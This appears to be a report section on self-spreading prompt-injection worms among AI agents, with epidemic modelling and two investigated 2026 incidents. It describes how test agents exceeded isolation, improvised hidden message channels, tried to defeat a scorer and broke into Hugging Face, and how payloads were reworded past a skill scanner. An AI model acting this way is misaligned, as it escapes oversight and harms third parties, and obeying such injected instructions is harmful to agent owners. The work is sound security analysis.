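Infected agents did not recover by themselves. In 90 further trials, the researchers restarted each agent five times, and the instruction was still in the file every time. On average, the agents acted on it after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on how it had arrived.

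### Copying and retelling

To see how far the worm could travel, the team started 90 chains, 30 for each route, and capped them at five hops. The worm might have gone further without the cap.

| Route | Average chain length | Success rate per hop |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 4.8 hops | 96% |
| Web page | 4.1 hops | 86% |
| Direct message | 3.0 hops | 74% |

These averages suggest that about 24 of the 30 skill chains reached the limit. The chains averaged 4.8 hops, which makes 144 successful hops. At a success rate of 96%, that took 150 attempts, so about six failed, each breaking one chain. The same calculation gives about 10 complete chains for web pages and almost none for direct messages.

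This is because skills and web pages are files, so the fifth agent downloads the same text as the first, however badly the agents in between describe it. A direct message changes because a model rewrites it at each hop. After a few hops, a "Coordinator directive" had become a "Peer suggestion", and the details of what to save had grown vaguer. The word-by-word check slowed this drift but did not stop it.

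The more reliable routes are easier to shut down. If someone takes down the web page or removes the skill from ClawHub, it can't infect any more agents. A direct message has no central copy to remove, and its changing wording makes it harder for a filter to recognise.

The chain tests apparently used MiniMax-M2.5, the team's default model and the one that complied most often. Chains of more resistant agents would be much shorter. Kimi-K2.5 passed the instruction on 55% of the time on average, so only about one chain in 20 would survive five hops (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). But an infected agent in a busy channel writes to many others, so a worm doesn't depend on a single chain.

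### A second framework

The team then adapted AgentWorm to Hermes Agent, the separately developed harness, again with MiniMax-M2.5. All three phases worked in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw. Zhang and colleagues call the rates comparable, which overstates their similarity, but a worm that succeeds more than half the time is still a serious problem.

Two features of Hermes made the attack harder. Hermes scans new skills for dangerous text patterns, and the scanner blocked the original payloads every time. The scanner doesn't assess meaning, so the researchers got past it by rewording the payloads. Hermes also loads only a short description of each skill at start-up, so the payload stays inactive until a conversation leads the agent to open the full text.

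The comparison did not include the web route because Hermes refuses to fetch pages from private network addresses, and the researchers' test pages were on a private network. That restriction would not block a page on the public internet, so the missing result is not evidence that Hermes is safe from such pages.

### Spread across frameworks

In May 2026 Zha and Wang reported worms in three frameworks, which they call A, B and C. They wrote a program that reads a framework's source code and traces how text in saved files can reach the model's context window. It found 31 entry points (11 in A, 12 in B and 8 in C). An agent could write to all of them with its normal permissions.

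Five of the entry points lead into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context window. The other 26 lead into the user prompt, where the current request appears. Malicious text worked better in the user prompt. Zha and Wang suggest this is because developers train models to treat the user prompt as direct orders and because models give extra weight to text just before their reply. If so, malicious text may be more dangerous in a to-do list than in the file that defines the agent's identity.

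Their worm uses such a list. Many agents run at regular intervals and read a file of pending tasks each time. Once an attacker's message has caused an agent to save the instruction in that file, the next scheduled check loads it back into the context window, and the agent sends it to a shared channel. No person has to do anything after the first message, so the worm's speed depends mainly on how often the agents run. With the half-hourly checks that Moltbook recommends, each hop would take up to 30 minutes.

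The worm completed three hops within each framework and three hops across frameworks. It needed no modification to cross between them because each agent wrote the instruction into whatever task file it had. In another test, an agent that could only handle files and messages passed the instruction to one with command-line access, which carried it out. An infected agent also sent out its own system prompt and workspace files.

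Zha and Wang also addressed the problem of retelling. They used one model to write candidate instructions, a second to summarise and paraphrase them as a real agent might, and a third to judge whether the result would still get an agent to save it and pass it on. Candidates that passed kept their purpose better than ordinary ones. If the improvement holds up, the weakness of AgentWorm's direct messages may be temporary.

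### Is reading more dangerous than writing?

Zha and Wang draw a broader conclusion from these results. Computer security usually treats writing as the threat to a system's integrity, because it changes things, and reading as a threat to confidentiality, because it reveals them. When an agent reads a stranger's text, however, the text can change what the agent does next. They describe the dangerous sequence as

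W(f) ≺ R(f) ≺ A,

where ≺ means "comes before". Attacker-influenced text is written to a file f (W), the model reads it back later (R), and the agent then takes a high-risk action (A), such as sending a message or running a command. The steps can be days apart and each may be permitted, so a check on any one of them can easily miss the danger.

One of their tests supports the emphasis on reading. When they stopped agents in framework A from writing files, the worm could no longer persist but still spread, because an agent only had to read a message to pass it on. But ranking reading above writing makes little sense for a worm that survives restarts. Their own formula requires both steps, since a poisoned file does no harm if no model reads it, and an agent can safely reread a file that never contains text from strangers. The useful part of the claim is that permission to read deserves as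 much scrutiny as permission to write.

It is hard to judge how reliable the attacks were, because Zha and Wang held back much of the evidence. They left out the frameworks' names and versions, the locations of the entry points and the text of the instructions while the maintainers worked on fixes, which is reasonable. But they also gave few measurements:

- They describe compliance as "high" for the user prompt and "lower" for the system prompt, and postpone the detailed figures to a later version.
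- They report that rewritten instructions survived retelling better, but not by how much.
- Their results on speed define a measure of elapsed time and then give no times.
- They report 100% compliance for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without the number of trials.

The study is therefore good evidence that a worm can cross from one framework to another, and no evidence of how often it would.

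### Worms that break into machines

AgentWorm and the worms of Zha and Wang spread by persuading agents, so they can infect only agents. Some prompt attacks use persuasion only to gain access. Lupinacci's team got agents to install ordinary remote-control malware, which then runs without a model. The attacker kept issuing orders through prompts in only two of the 36 attacks in *The Promptware Kill Chain*.

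*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a different kind of worm, one that is itself an AI agent and attacks ordinary computers, which need not run any AI. (This Guan is Jonas, not the Aonan Guan who attacked the coding agents on GitHub.) The worm examines each machine for a weakness and works out an attack to suit. Older worms such as WannaCry carried a fixed set of attacks, so owners could stop them by fixing a few known flaws.

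The worm uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download, that is small enough to run on a single graphics processor. When the worm takes over a machine with such a processor, it installs a copy of the model there. Copies of the worm on weaker machines send their queries to that copy of the model. No AI company can cut the worm off, because it doesn't use any company's service.

The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated virtual network of 33 machines, each of which they had given common security flaws. On average, the worm gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 61.8% of the network. The researchers also report that it exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The 73.8% figure matches 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of flaws the worm identified.

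The 61.8% can't be compared with AgentWorm's 63%, because the first is the share of a network that a worm reached in a week and the second is the share of trials in which one agent infected another. The two worms also require different defences. An agent that ignores strangers' instructions is safe from AgentWorm, but its computer may still have a flaw that the other worm can exploit.

### From the test channel to a real one

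Every AgentWorm trial began with an agent whose file the researchers had already edited, so the rates measure how the worm spreads between agents, not how it infects the first one. This limitation may not matter much, because Alice infected Bob using only messages, which an attacker in the same chat could presumably have sent.

A bigger problem is that Bob had up to 24 turns of conversation with Alice in a test channel where no one else was talking. In a real group, other messages would take up space in the context window, and a person might ask why one agent was telling another to edit its settings. Some platforms also shorten or filter messages. For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues expect real infections to be slower and to succeed less often at each hop. Zha and Wang connected their agents to Slack and Telegram, which is more realistic, but they owned all the accounts.

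All the OpenClaw agents in the main trials ran with default settings, without a sandbox or a list of approved commands. Many people probably run OpenClaw in much the same way, since owners have to switch on the sandbox themselves, but the rates don't apply to those who have done so.

The choice of models also limits the results. The AgentWorm trials used five open-weight models. Four were among the ten that OpenClaw users chose most often on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, so they represent a good part of the population. Agents that run on the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google may behave quite differently. The experiments on those companies' models used GPT-4o, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and others of the same age or older. Among these experiments, only Zha and Wang's test of two small models measured spread over several hops between separately owned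 agents.

Most of these differences would probably make a worm less successful outside the laboratory, but two could make it more successful. Zhang and colleagues used fixed message templates, which a real attacker would improve after each failure. They also stopped after three attempts, while an infected agent in a real channel could keep trying for weeks.

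## Epidemic models: how far an infection could spread

Nobody has released a worm among tens of thousands of separately owned agents as an experiment, so forecasts on that scale come from mathematical models. Kephart and White adapted models of human disease to computer viruses in 1991, according to the survey *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007). Zhang and colleagues used such a model to project AgentWorm's spread through 40,000 OpenClaw agents, and concluded that 95% to 97% would stay infected if owners cleaned them only occasionally.

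### The susceptible-infected-susceptible model

In this model, usually shortened to SIS, every agent is either susceptible, meaning it doesn't carry the worm but could catch it, or infected, meaning it carries the worm and passes it on. A cleaned agent becomes susceptible again, because the next message could reinfect it. The common cold behaves roughly like this, whereas measles leaves survivors immune.

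Time passes in cycles, and three numbers describe what happens in each:

- k is how many other agents an infected agent contacts.
- p is the chance that a contact infects a susceptible agent.
- g is the chance that someone cleans an infected agent.

At the start, nearly every contact is susceptible, so one infected agent becomes 1 + kp infected agents, of which a share 1 − g escapes cleaning. The number of infected agents grows if (1 + kp)(1 − g) is more than 1. With k = 5, p = 0.84 and g = 0.05, this is 5.2 × 0.95 = 4.94, or almost fivefold growth in a cycle.

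Growth slows as the worm runs out of susceptible agents. To model this, Zhang and colleagues convert the figures for each cycle into continuous rates, b = ln(1 + kp) for infection and c = −ln(1 − g) for cleaning. If i is the infected share of the population, only a share 1 − i of contacts can produce a new infection, so

di/dt = b·i·(1 − i) − c·i.

The infection levels off when new infections balance cleanings, which happens when b(1 − i) = c. The lasting infected share is therefore 1 − c/b. If c is at least as large as b, the worm dies out.

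### AgentWorm's forecast

For MiniMax-M2.5, the model that AgentWorm infected most often, p is 0.84. With five contacts and 5% cleaning per cycle, b = ln 5.2 ≈ 1.649 and c = −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.051. The lasting share is 1 − 0.051/1.649, or about 97%, which is roughly 38,800 of the 40,000 agents. The formula gives these results for other values:

| Contacts per cycle (k) | Success rate (p) | Cleaned per cycle (g) | Lasting infected share |
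|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.84 (MiniMax-M2.5) | 5% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.40 (Kimi-K2.5) | 5% | 95% |
| 5 | 0.84 | 50% | 58% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 50% | 37% |
| 1 | 0.63 (average of five models) | 5% | 90% |
| 1 | 0.63 | 50% | 0% |

Only p comes from the laboratory trials, and it hardly affects the main forecast. When owners clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, cutting p from 0.84 to 0.40 lowers the lasting share by two percentage points. Zhang and colleagues chose k and g, and raising g from 5% to 50% lowers the share by 39 to 58 points. The forecast of 95% to 97% therefore depends mostly on assumptions about how often agents meet and how often owners clean them.

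Zhang and colleagues also don't define how long a cycle lasts. When g is 5%, an infection lasts 20 cycles on average. If a cycle is half an hour, the interval Moltbook recommends between check-ins, that average is 10 hours, which would be a quick response from most owners. If a cycle is a day, the average is almost three weeks. They call five contacts per cycle conservative, but infecting one agent in their trials could take up to 24 turns of conversation, so five contacts could mean 120 turns.

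They expect a population of MiniMax agents to approach its lasting level in seven or eight cycles. Elsewhere they write that it would be nearly saturated in about five. That is impossible if the worm starts from one agent, because five cycles of growth produce at most 5.2⁵ (about 3,800) infected agents, even without any cleaning.

### How many agents would have to be immune

Zhang and colleagues don't calculate how many immune agents would stop the worm, but the answer follows from their formula. Suppose that a share v of agents, spread evenly through the population, can neither catch the worm nor pass it on. Contacts with them are wasted, so kp becomes kp(1 − v). The worm stops growing when [1 + kp(1 − v)](1 − g) = 1, which gives

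v = 1 − [g/(1 − g)]/(kp).

With k = 5 and p = 0.63, kp is 3.15. If owners clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, v is 1 − 0.0526/3.15, or about 98%, so only about 670 of the 40,000 agents could remain vulnerable. If they clean half, v is 1 − 1/3.15, or about 68%. A defence that instead made every agent harder to infect would have to lower p to about 1% with 5% cleaning, or 20% with half cleaned.

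Faster cleaning could also stop the worm, even with no immune agents. Zhang and colleagues write that frequent cleaning alone can't prevent a large outbreak, but they tested no cleaning rate above 50%. At k = 5 and p = 0.63, the worm dies out under their formula if owners clean more than 76% of infected agents per cycle. People would struggle to do that every half-hour, but software that automatically restored workspace files might manage it.

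### Owners who notice and fixes that everyone shares

The model keeps g constant, but an owner who discovers the worm can warn others, who then check their own agents. Many owners would also change a setting rather than leave a cleaned agent open to reinfection. ClawHub could remove an infected skill, or OpenClaw could publish an update, and either would lower p for many agents at once. Leaving out these responses makes the forecast too pessimistic over weeks or months. It matters less at the start, because with half-hour cycles the worm would be near its peak in about four hours.

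A constant p is just as doubtful. The epidemic model treats each contact as independent, so an agent that resists the worm today may be infected tomorrow. But resistance may depend largely on an agent's model and settings, which stay the same from one contact to the next. If 63% of agents were always infected on contact and 37% never were, the average success rate would still be 63%, but the worm could never infect more than 63% of the population.

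Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* analysed records of 814 computer viruses from 1996 to 2000. Antivirus software could usually deal with a new virus within days or weeks, but people evidently didn't install it, because strains had a characteristic lifetime of six to nine months for one type of virus and about 14 months for the other two. Even so, the viruses that persisted infected only a tiny fraction of computers. An SIS model in which every computer has the same number of contacts can produce such a low share only if the virus spreads barely fast enough to survive, which is unlikely to be true of every virus.

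### Unequal attention

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani explained the low share by letting the number of contacts vary. In a population of 100 agents, for example, 90 might have one contact each and 10 might have 41 each. The average is still five, but 410 of the 500 contacts lead to the busy ten. A worm that follows a random contact will therefore probably reach a busy agent, which can pass it to many others. An agent reached this way has an average of ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ contacts (the mean of the squared contact counts divided by the mean count), or 33.8 in this example. The worm can therefore survive with about a seventh of the success rate it would need if every agent had five contacts.

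In a scale-free network, a few members have very many links and most have few. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found that on many such networks, the minimum infection rate a virus needs to survive falls to zero as the network grows. But a weak virus infects very few members. For the network they studied, the share of members infected in the long run is approximately 2e^(−1/(mλ)), where λ is the infection rate per link divided by the cure rate and m is half the average number of links. With six links on average and λ = 0.05, the share is about 0.25%. If every member had exactly six links, the same virus would die out, because λ would have to exceed 1/6 for it to survive. Unequal contacts should therefore matter most for a worm that most agents refuse, whereas AgentWorm at its laboratory success rates would spread with or without them.

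Attention on Moltbook is unequal. Wang, Luo and Bai (2026), in *Toward AI Agent Behavior Research*, found that the top 10% of 70,033 early posts received 96.64% of the upvotes. People's attention can be nearly as concentrated, although Wang, Luo and Bai consider the inequality on Moltbook more extreme. The top 20% of Moltbook accounts received 98.8% of upvotes in *Let There Be Claws* (2026), while the top 20% of sampled Twitter users received 93% of retweets in *Attention Inequality in Social Media* (2016). Moltbook may have become less unequal. The top 1% of accounts received 97% of upvotes in *Let There Be Claws*, but 43.5% in the data used by *Form Without Function*.

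These figures don't prove that a weak worm could survive on Moltbook. Upvotes aren't contacts, and although many agents read a popular account, that account doesn't necessarily read many others. Wang and colleagues found that only 9.8% of interactions were mutual. In the scale-free model, links work both ways, so a well-connected member both catches and spreads the virus easily. If every agent read five others, regardless of its own popularity, a popular account would be no more likely than any other to catch the worm. The average number of onward contacts would fall back to five, and the worm would lose the advantage it has in the scale-free model.

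Unequal attention would still make outbreaks less predictable. Most infected agents would reach almost nobody by posting. Over 60 days, 72% of posts received no comment, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026). But one post from an infected popular account could reach much of the forum, especially since Moltbook's "hot" page shows popular posts to even more agents (*When AI Agents Teach Each Other*, 2026). An attacker would therefore try to infect popular accounts first.

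Tightly knit groups can have the opposite effect, because many of an infected agent's contacts already carry the worm. Eguíluz and Klemm, in *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks*, found that such clustering, together with the way well-connected members link to one another, can restore a minimum rate of spread that an infection needs to survive. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, found both clusters and hubs on Moltbook. Which effect would be stronger is unknown, partly because agents also meet in private chats on Telegram, Discord and elsewhere, and no one has published a map of those contacts.

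### A million simulated agents

Two years before AgentWorm, *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to a million agents. In the largest run, every agent used LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads images and text. Each round, the simulation paired agents at random. One agent chose an image from its album and asked a question about it, and the other answered and saved the image in its own album. The attack was an image with small changes computed to make agents keep choosing it and produce harmful text. An agent recovered when newer images pushed the altered one out of its album.

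The equation is the SIS model again. If β is the chance that an infected questioner infects its partner and γ is the chance of recovery, the long-run share of infected agents is 1 − 2γ/β, and the attack dies out if β is at most 2γ. The factor of 2 comes from only half the agents asking questions in any round.

Almost all of the million agents were infected within 27 to 31 rounds. Gu and colleagues started this run with the image in 1,024 albums to save computation, although they present the attack as starting from a single agent. By their formula, starting from one agent would add about 14 rounds under ideal conditions. Recovery made a visible difference in smaller tests with 256 agents. In one version of the attack, 88% of agents were producing the harmful text after 16 rounds when albums held six images, compared with 54% when they held two.

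The simulation closely matched the equation, as expected, because the researchers made the agents mix at random. The match confirms the mathematics but can't show that real agents meet this way. The attack also depended on an image tailored to the model, and the malicious text prompts tested for comparison infected no agents. AgentWorm's success with ordinary text is therefore a bigger change since 2024 than any increase in simulation size.

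Some later forecasts concern AI programs that break into computers instead of persuading other agents. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* describes a simulator from the research group Palisade Research in which one such program made 13,000 copies of itself in 12 hours. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets, which is equivalent to removing the factor 1 − i from the SIS equation, so growth never slows. Palisade calls the result an upper limit. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) reports Anthropic's October 2026 projection of a slower worm that would take days to copy itself between household devices. Anthropic's researchers called their estimate rough because they had based it on one past botnet and one type of device.

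### Has an agent worm spread in the wild?

By early December 2026, no public report had documented a worm spreading from agent to agent outside a test. In the closest demonstration in a widely used product, Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a Word document that made Microsoft's Copilot assistant halve the financial figures in a new report and copy the instructions into it. He did not release the worm, but he got past two attempted fixes, the second within a day, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*. The instructions spread only when someone has Copilot write or edit a document, so their speed depends on how often office workers do that.

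OpenAI also found self-copying instructions that spread through agents' emails and files, but only in simulations (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*).

Two real outbreaks of self-spreading malware, Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma, moved through shared software packages in May and June 2026. Mini Shai-Hulud compromised more than 170 packages. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* explains that the malware also used the configuration files of AI coding assistants to keep running. Both outbreaks spread without one agent having to persuade another.

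In October, the security company Symantec described a malicious agent whose instructions it had captured with a decoy server. The agent was designed to find exposed AI models, use them to run its attacks and reinfect machines it had already compromised. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* notes that the decoy did not run the attacker's tools, and TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* adds that Symantec did not say how many victims there were. The instructions are good evidence that someone was trying to build a self-sustaining attack, but not that the attack succeeded in sustaining itself.

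An infection of 95% of OpenClaw agents would be hard to miss, so the lack of reports is fairly strong evidence that nothing of that size has happened. It is much weaker evidence against a small outbreak, particularly among asymptomatic carriers.

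## Investigated incidents: hijacked hosts and agents that broke into real systems

Two incidents in 2026 left enough records for investigators to retrace them step by step. Neither was an agent worm. In February, someone published a tampered version of Cline, an open-source coding tool, apparently after giving instructions to the maintainers' AI agent. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to. Both incidents have been called hijackings, but only the Cline incident involved an attacker who turned an agent against its owner.

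### How a stranger reached Cline's releases

Cline's maintainers added the agent on 21 December 2025. It ran a Claude model on GitHub Actions and handled new issues from any GitHub user. The harness copied each issue's title straight into the prompt and let the agent run commands. Aonan Guan and Elad Meged later attacked other companies' agents through much the same combination of user-written text in the prompt and the ability to run commands.

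The agent could not publish software itself. It could only read the project's code and write on issues, according to *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026). But GitHub lets the jobs in a project share a cache, a store of files that helps later jobs finish sooner, and Cline's nightly release job loaded files from it. An attacker who controlled the agent could put altered files in the cache, wait for the release job to run them, and copy the credentials the job used to publish Cline. The nightly job released only test versions, but its credentials also worked for ordinary releases.

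The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw in late December and reported it through GitHub on 1 January. In *Clinejection* (2026), he says he sent three emails and a message to Cline's chief executive over the next five weeks and received only a ticket number. He had tested the attack on a copy of the project, and Claude Opus 4.5 ran his injected command every time, though he doesn't say how many tests he ran. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within half an hour.

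Cline then tried to cancel its publishing credentials but deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which users download its command-line program. Staff checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed one. On 10 February an anonymous correspondent told Khan they had Cline credentials that still worked. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked everything.

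At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish a new version of the command-line program. It matched the previous version except for its number and an added instruction that installed OpenClaw on the user's machine. The tampered version remained available for about eight hours. It was downloaded about 4,000 times, according to a blog post quoted in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). The number of machines may be lower, because automated systems download packages too.

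Rizwan calls OpenClaw a legitimate project that poses no security risk. An installed copy probably does little until somebody connects it to a model. Still, these users had not agreed to a second agent on their computers, and eight hours was long enough to deliver a password stealer instead.

### Was it prompt injection?

In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) traced the attack backwards with an AI tool's help. In a public archive of GitHub activity, he found a deleted issue with an injected instruction in its title. An unknown account had opened the issue on 28 January, 12 days before Khan's article. Five minutes later, the title read "user error" and the issue was closed.

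The instruction closely resembled the ones Khan had tried. Khan confirmed to Bargury that his test copy of the project had been public, so anyone watching his GitHub activity could have read his attempts from 2 January onwards. The attacker therefore seems to have learned of the flaw from Khan, the researcher trying to get it fixed.

| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Any GitHub user could make the agent run commands | Khan's tests, Rizwan's account | confirmed |
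| A stranger opened an issue with an injected instruction | archived copy of the deleted issue | confirmed |
| Cline's agent obeyed it | no published log | likely |
| The stranger altered the shared cache | odd failures in nightly jobs, 31 January to 3 February | likely |
| The altered files copied the npm token | an anonymous claim, later use of the token | likely |
| Someone published a tampered version with that token | Rizwan's account | confirmed |
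| The tampered version installed OpenClaw | comparison of the two versions | confirmed |

Confirming the three unconfirmed steps would prove that prompt injection caused the release. Khan thought the triage agent was the most obvious way in but said the route was unclear. The failures he noticed in the nightly jobs matched the traces of a tool he had published for testing this kind of flaw, which is consistent with a copycat. Rizwan writes only that an attacker could have used an issue title. He doesn't report what the agent did on 28 January, which Cline is best placed to know.

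Bargury is confident that the same person opened the issue and published the release, and that this person was a bug hunter rather than a criminal. The account had attacked a test project belonging to the software company New Relic a day earlier, and the tampered release contained no malware. This is decent evidence about whoever opened the issue, but weaker evidence about who published the release almost three weeks later. By then, the thief could have given or sold the token to someone else who used it.

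Cline compared every version published since December with its source code and found no other tampering. It also stopped using long-lived npm tokens, which a thief could copy and use weeks later.

### Tens of thousands of agents and some impossible tasks

The July breach began as an OpenAI test of how well its models could exploit software flaws. The test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to attack a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a secret string, the flag. OpenAI turned off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days.

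Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI-safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 95% of the agents involved in the breach ran on an unreleased research model and the other 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to customers. OpenAI says in its technical report that it had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

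ExploitGym's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of the tasks could not be solved as intended, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget had a long time to look for another way to pass. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. This failed because the agents shared an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents discovered that they could use the service to leave messages for one another, and later that they could reach the internet through it.

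One agent, stuck on an impossible task, posted a request for ideas on an unsanctioned message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

### What the agents were after

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, which gave them the answer to every task. But they had concluded from the published ExploitGym paper that the scorer would also check the record of their work and disqualify any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they spent days trying to defeat that check. OpenAI's scorer had no such check, and the agents could have received full marks at once by submitting the flags.

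Some agents soon began to act somewhat like managers. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newer agent began giving out assignments. While it was active, it issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to it. Some agents also acted as recruiters, looking for others with little budget left and pressing them to sacrifice their own tasks in experiments that might help everyone.

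Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which could reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them to the board. OpenAI counts 14 credentials in the dataset, while Wijk and colleagues mention two that worked.

Early the next morning, the same agent uploaded a dataset built to make Hugging Face's server disclose internal data. The server returned credentials for the company's production systems. After a second agent reproduced the result, hundreds of agents abandoned other projects to join in. That afternoon an agent ran commands on a Hugging Face server, and in under 13 hours the group went from controlling one process to having administrator access in several server clusters.

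The investigators disagree about the motive. Hugging Face inferred that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's solutions, according to the company's summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026). OpenAI describes it similarly. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, since they already had a way to produce the flags and many had decided their tasks were impossible.

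Wijk and colleagues had better evidence of the agents' purpose because they could search the agents' chains of thought, the text a model generates while working towards its next action. Hugging Face had to infer a purpose from commands and stolen files. A chain of thought isn't a complete or reliable record of why a model acts, but here it fits the agents' behaviour. The agent that gave out so many assignments stopped pursuing Hugging Face when it found no connection to the test's targets. On either reading, the agents did serious damage to the company's security while trying to cheat on a test, and weren't seeking its money or its customers' data.

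### Did the agents hijack each other?

The breach shows how quickly a request can spread among agents that read one another's messages. Of 533 agents active on the board as the attack accelerated, more than 90% soon took part. However, the agents already had a common interest in fooling the scorer. No outsider planted instructions on the board, and no agent's text copied itself into another's workspace files the way AgentWorm's text did.

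Wijk and colleagues found chains of thought in which agents described the attack as unethical and outside the task, then joined it because the results would help the other agents. At least one agent judged the uploads malicious and did not take part. Agents may also have treated assignments on the board as instructions, much as agents in laboratory experiments obeyed requests from their teammates.

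OpenAI traces part of this to training. It teaches its models to divide up work through an official collaboration tool, and its review found that some had learned to improvise their own communication channels when the tool was switched off. Serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply during one of the research model's training runs. Agents had also earned rewards for getting into off-limits parts of their environment. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on OpenAI's own analysis, which Wijk and colleagues did not check.

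The board's effects outlasted the agents that wrote on it. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material and code that the earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to regain administrator access to the package service. Nobody had sent them a message, but shared storage can carry a compromise from one test to the next through the files that agents leave behind.

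### Two months of warnings

OpenAI did not learn from its own monitoring that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face noticed the attack because it used a language model to sort security alerts, and it shut the intruders out on 13 July. On 16 July, the company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion, but it did not know which model had powered the system.

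OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about agents attacking its own infrastructure. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, which had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that it was responsible.

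There had been earlier chances to notice. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's technical report as an account of several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The main ones were:

- In mid-May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in the package service.
- By 26 May, some had used the service to reach the internet. Around then an internal team saw both the messages and the forbidden internet access. In a separate training run, agents also used six exposed Hugging Face credentials.
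- On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the service. Staff found that agents had gained administrator access more than a week earlier.

OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the flaws it knew about, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. A new message board appeared the next day. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not know at the time that the board existed or understand why it mattered.

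Judging all of these signs by what followed would be unfair, because staff who run hacking tests expect strange behaviour, and an agent that leaves a note asking for a missing file does not look like the start of a break-in. The decision to resume after 4 July is harder to defend, because by then agents had taken over a shared service from inside their supposed isolation. The repairs dealt with the flaws used in that episode, but the same kind of agent went back to the same service with the same impossible tasks.

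### What Hugging Face lost

By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. On 13 July they changed a private repository and opened a draft pull request, but nobody merged or released the change.

Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a link with ExploitGym or a related test. The only other customer records they read were technical data about searches. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets. The agents accessed little for a group with administrator access to several clusters, probably more because they were interested in one test than because any defence stopped them.

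The damage might also have been greater if the agents had kept running. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many stopped at the same time, including the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended them, since the agents had not been discussing running low on budget. Activity had therefore fallen well before Hugging Face revoked the remaining access.

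### Whose logs?

Hugging Face's reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The company rebuilt them from its own logs and from files it recovered on an outside server the agents had used as a base, so this evidence of what happened inside Hugging Face does not depend on OpenAI's account. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but they refused because the logs were full of real attack commands, so it ran an open-weight model on its own machines.

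The figures of 1,200 agents, 70,000 messages and files, and 700 attackers depend on records that OpenAI supplied. Wijk and colleagues received about 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the research model.

Wijk and colleagues tested whether the records were complete. They took 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of relevant activity on the board. OpenAI would therefore have had trouble hiding a large group of participants. OpenAI also estimated that this board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the package service, but Wijk and colleagues say they did not examine that estimate carefully.

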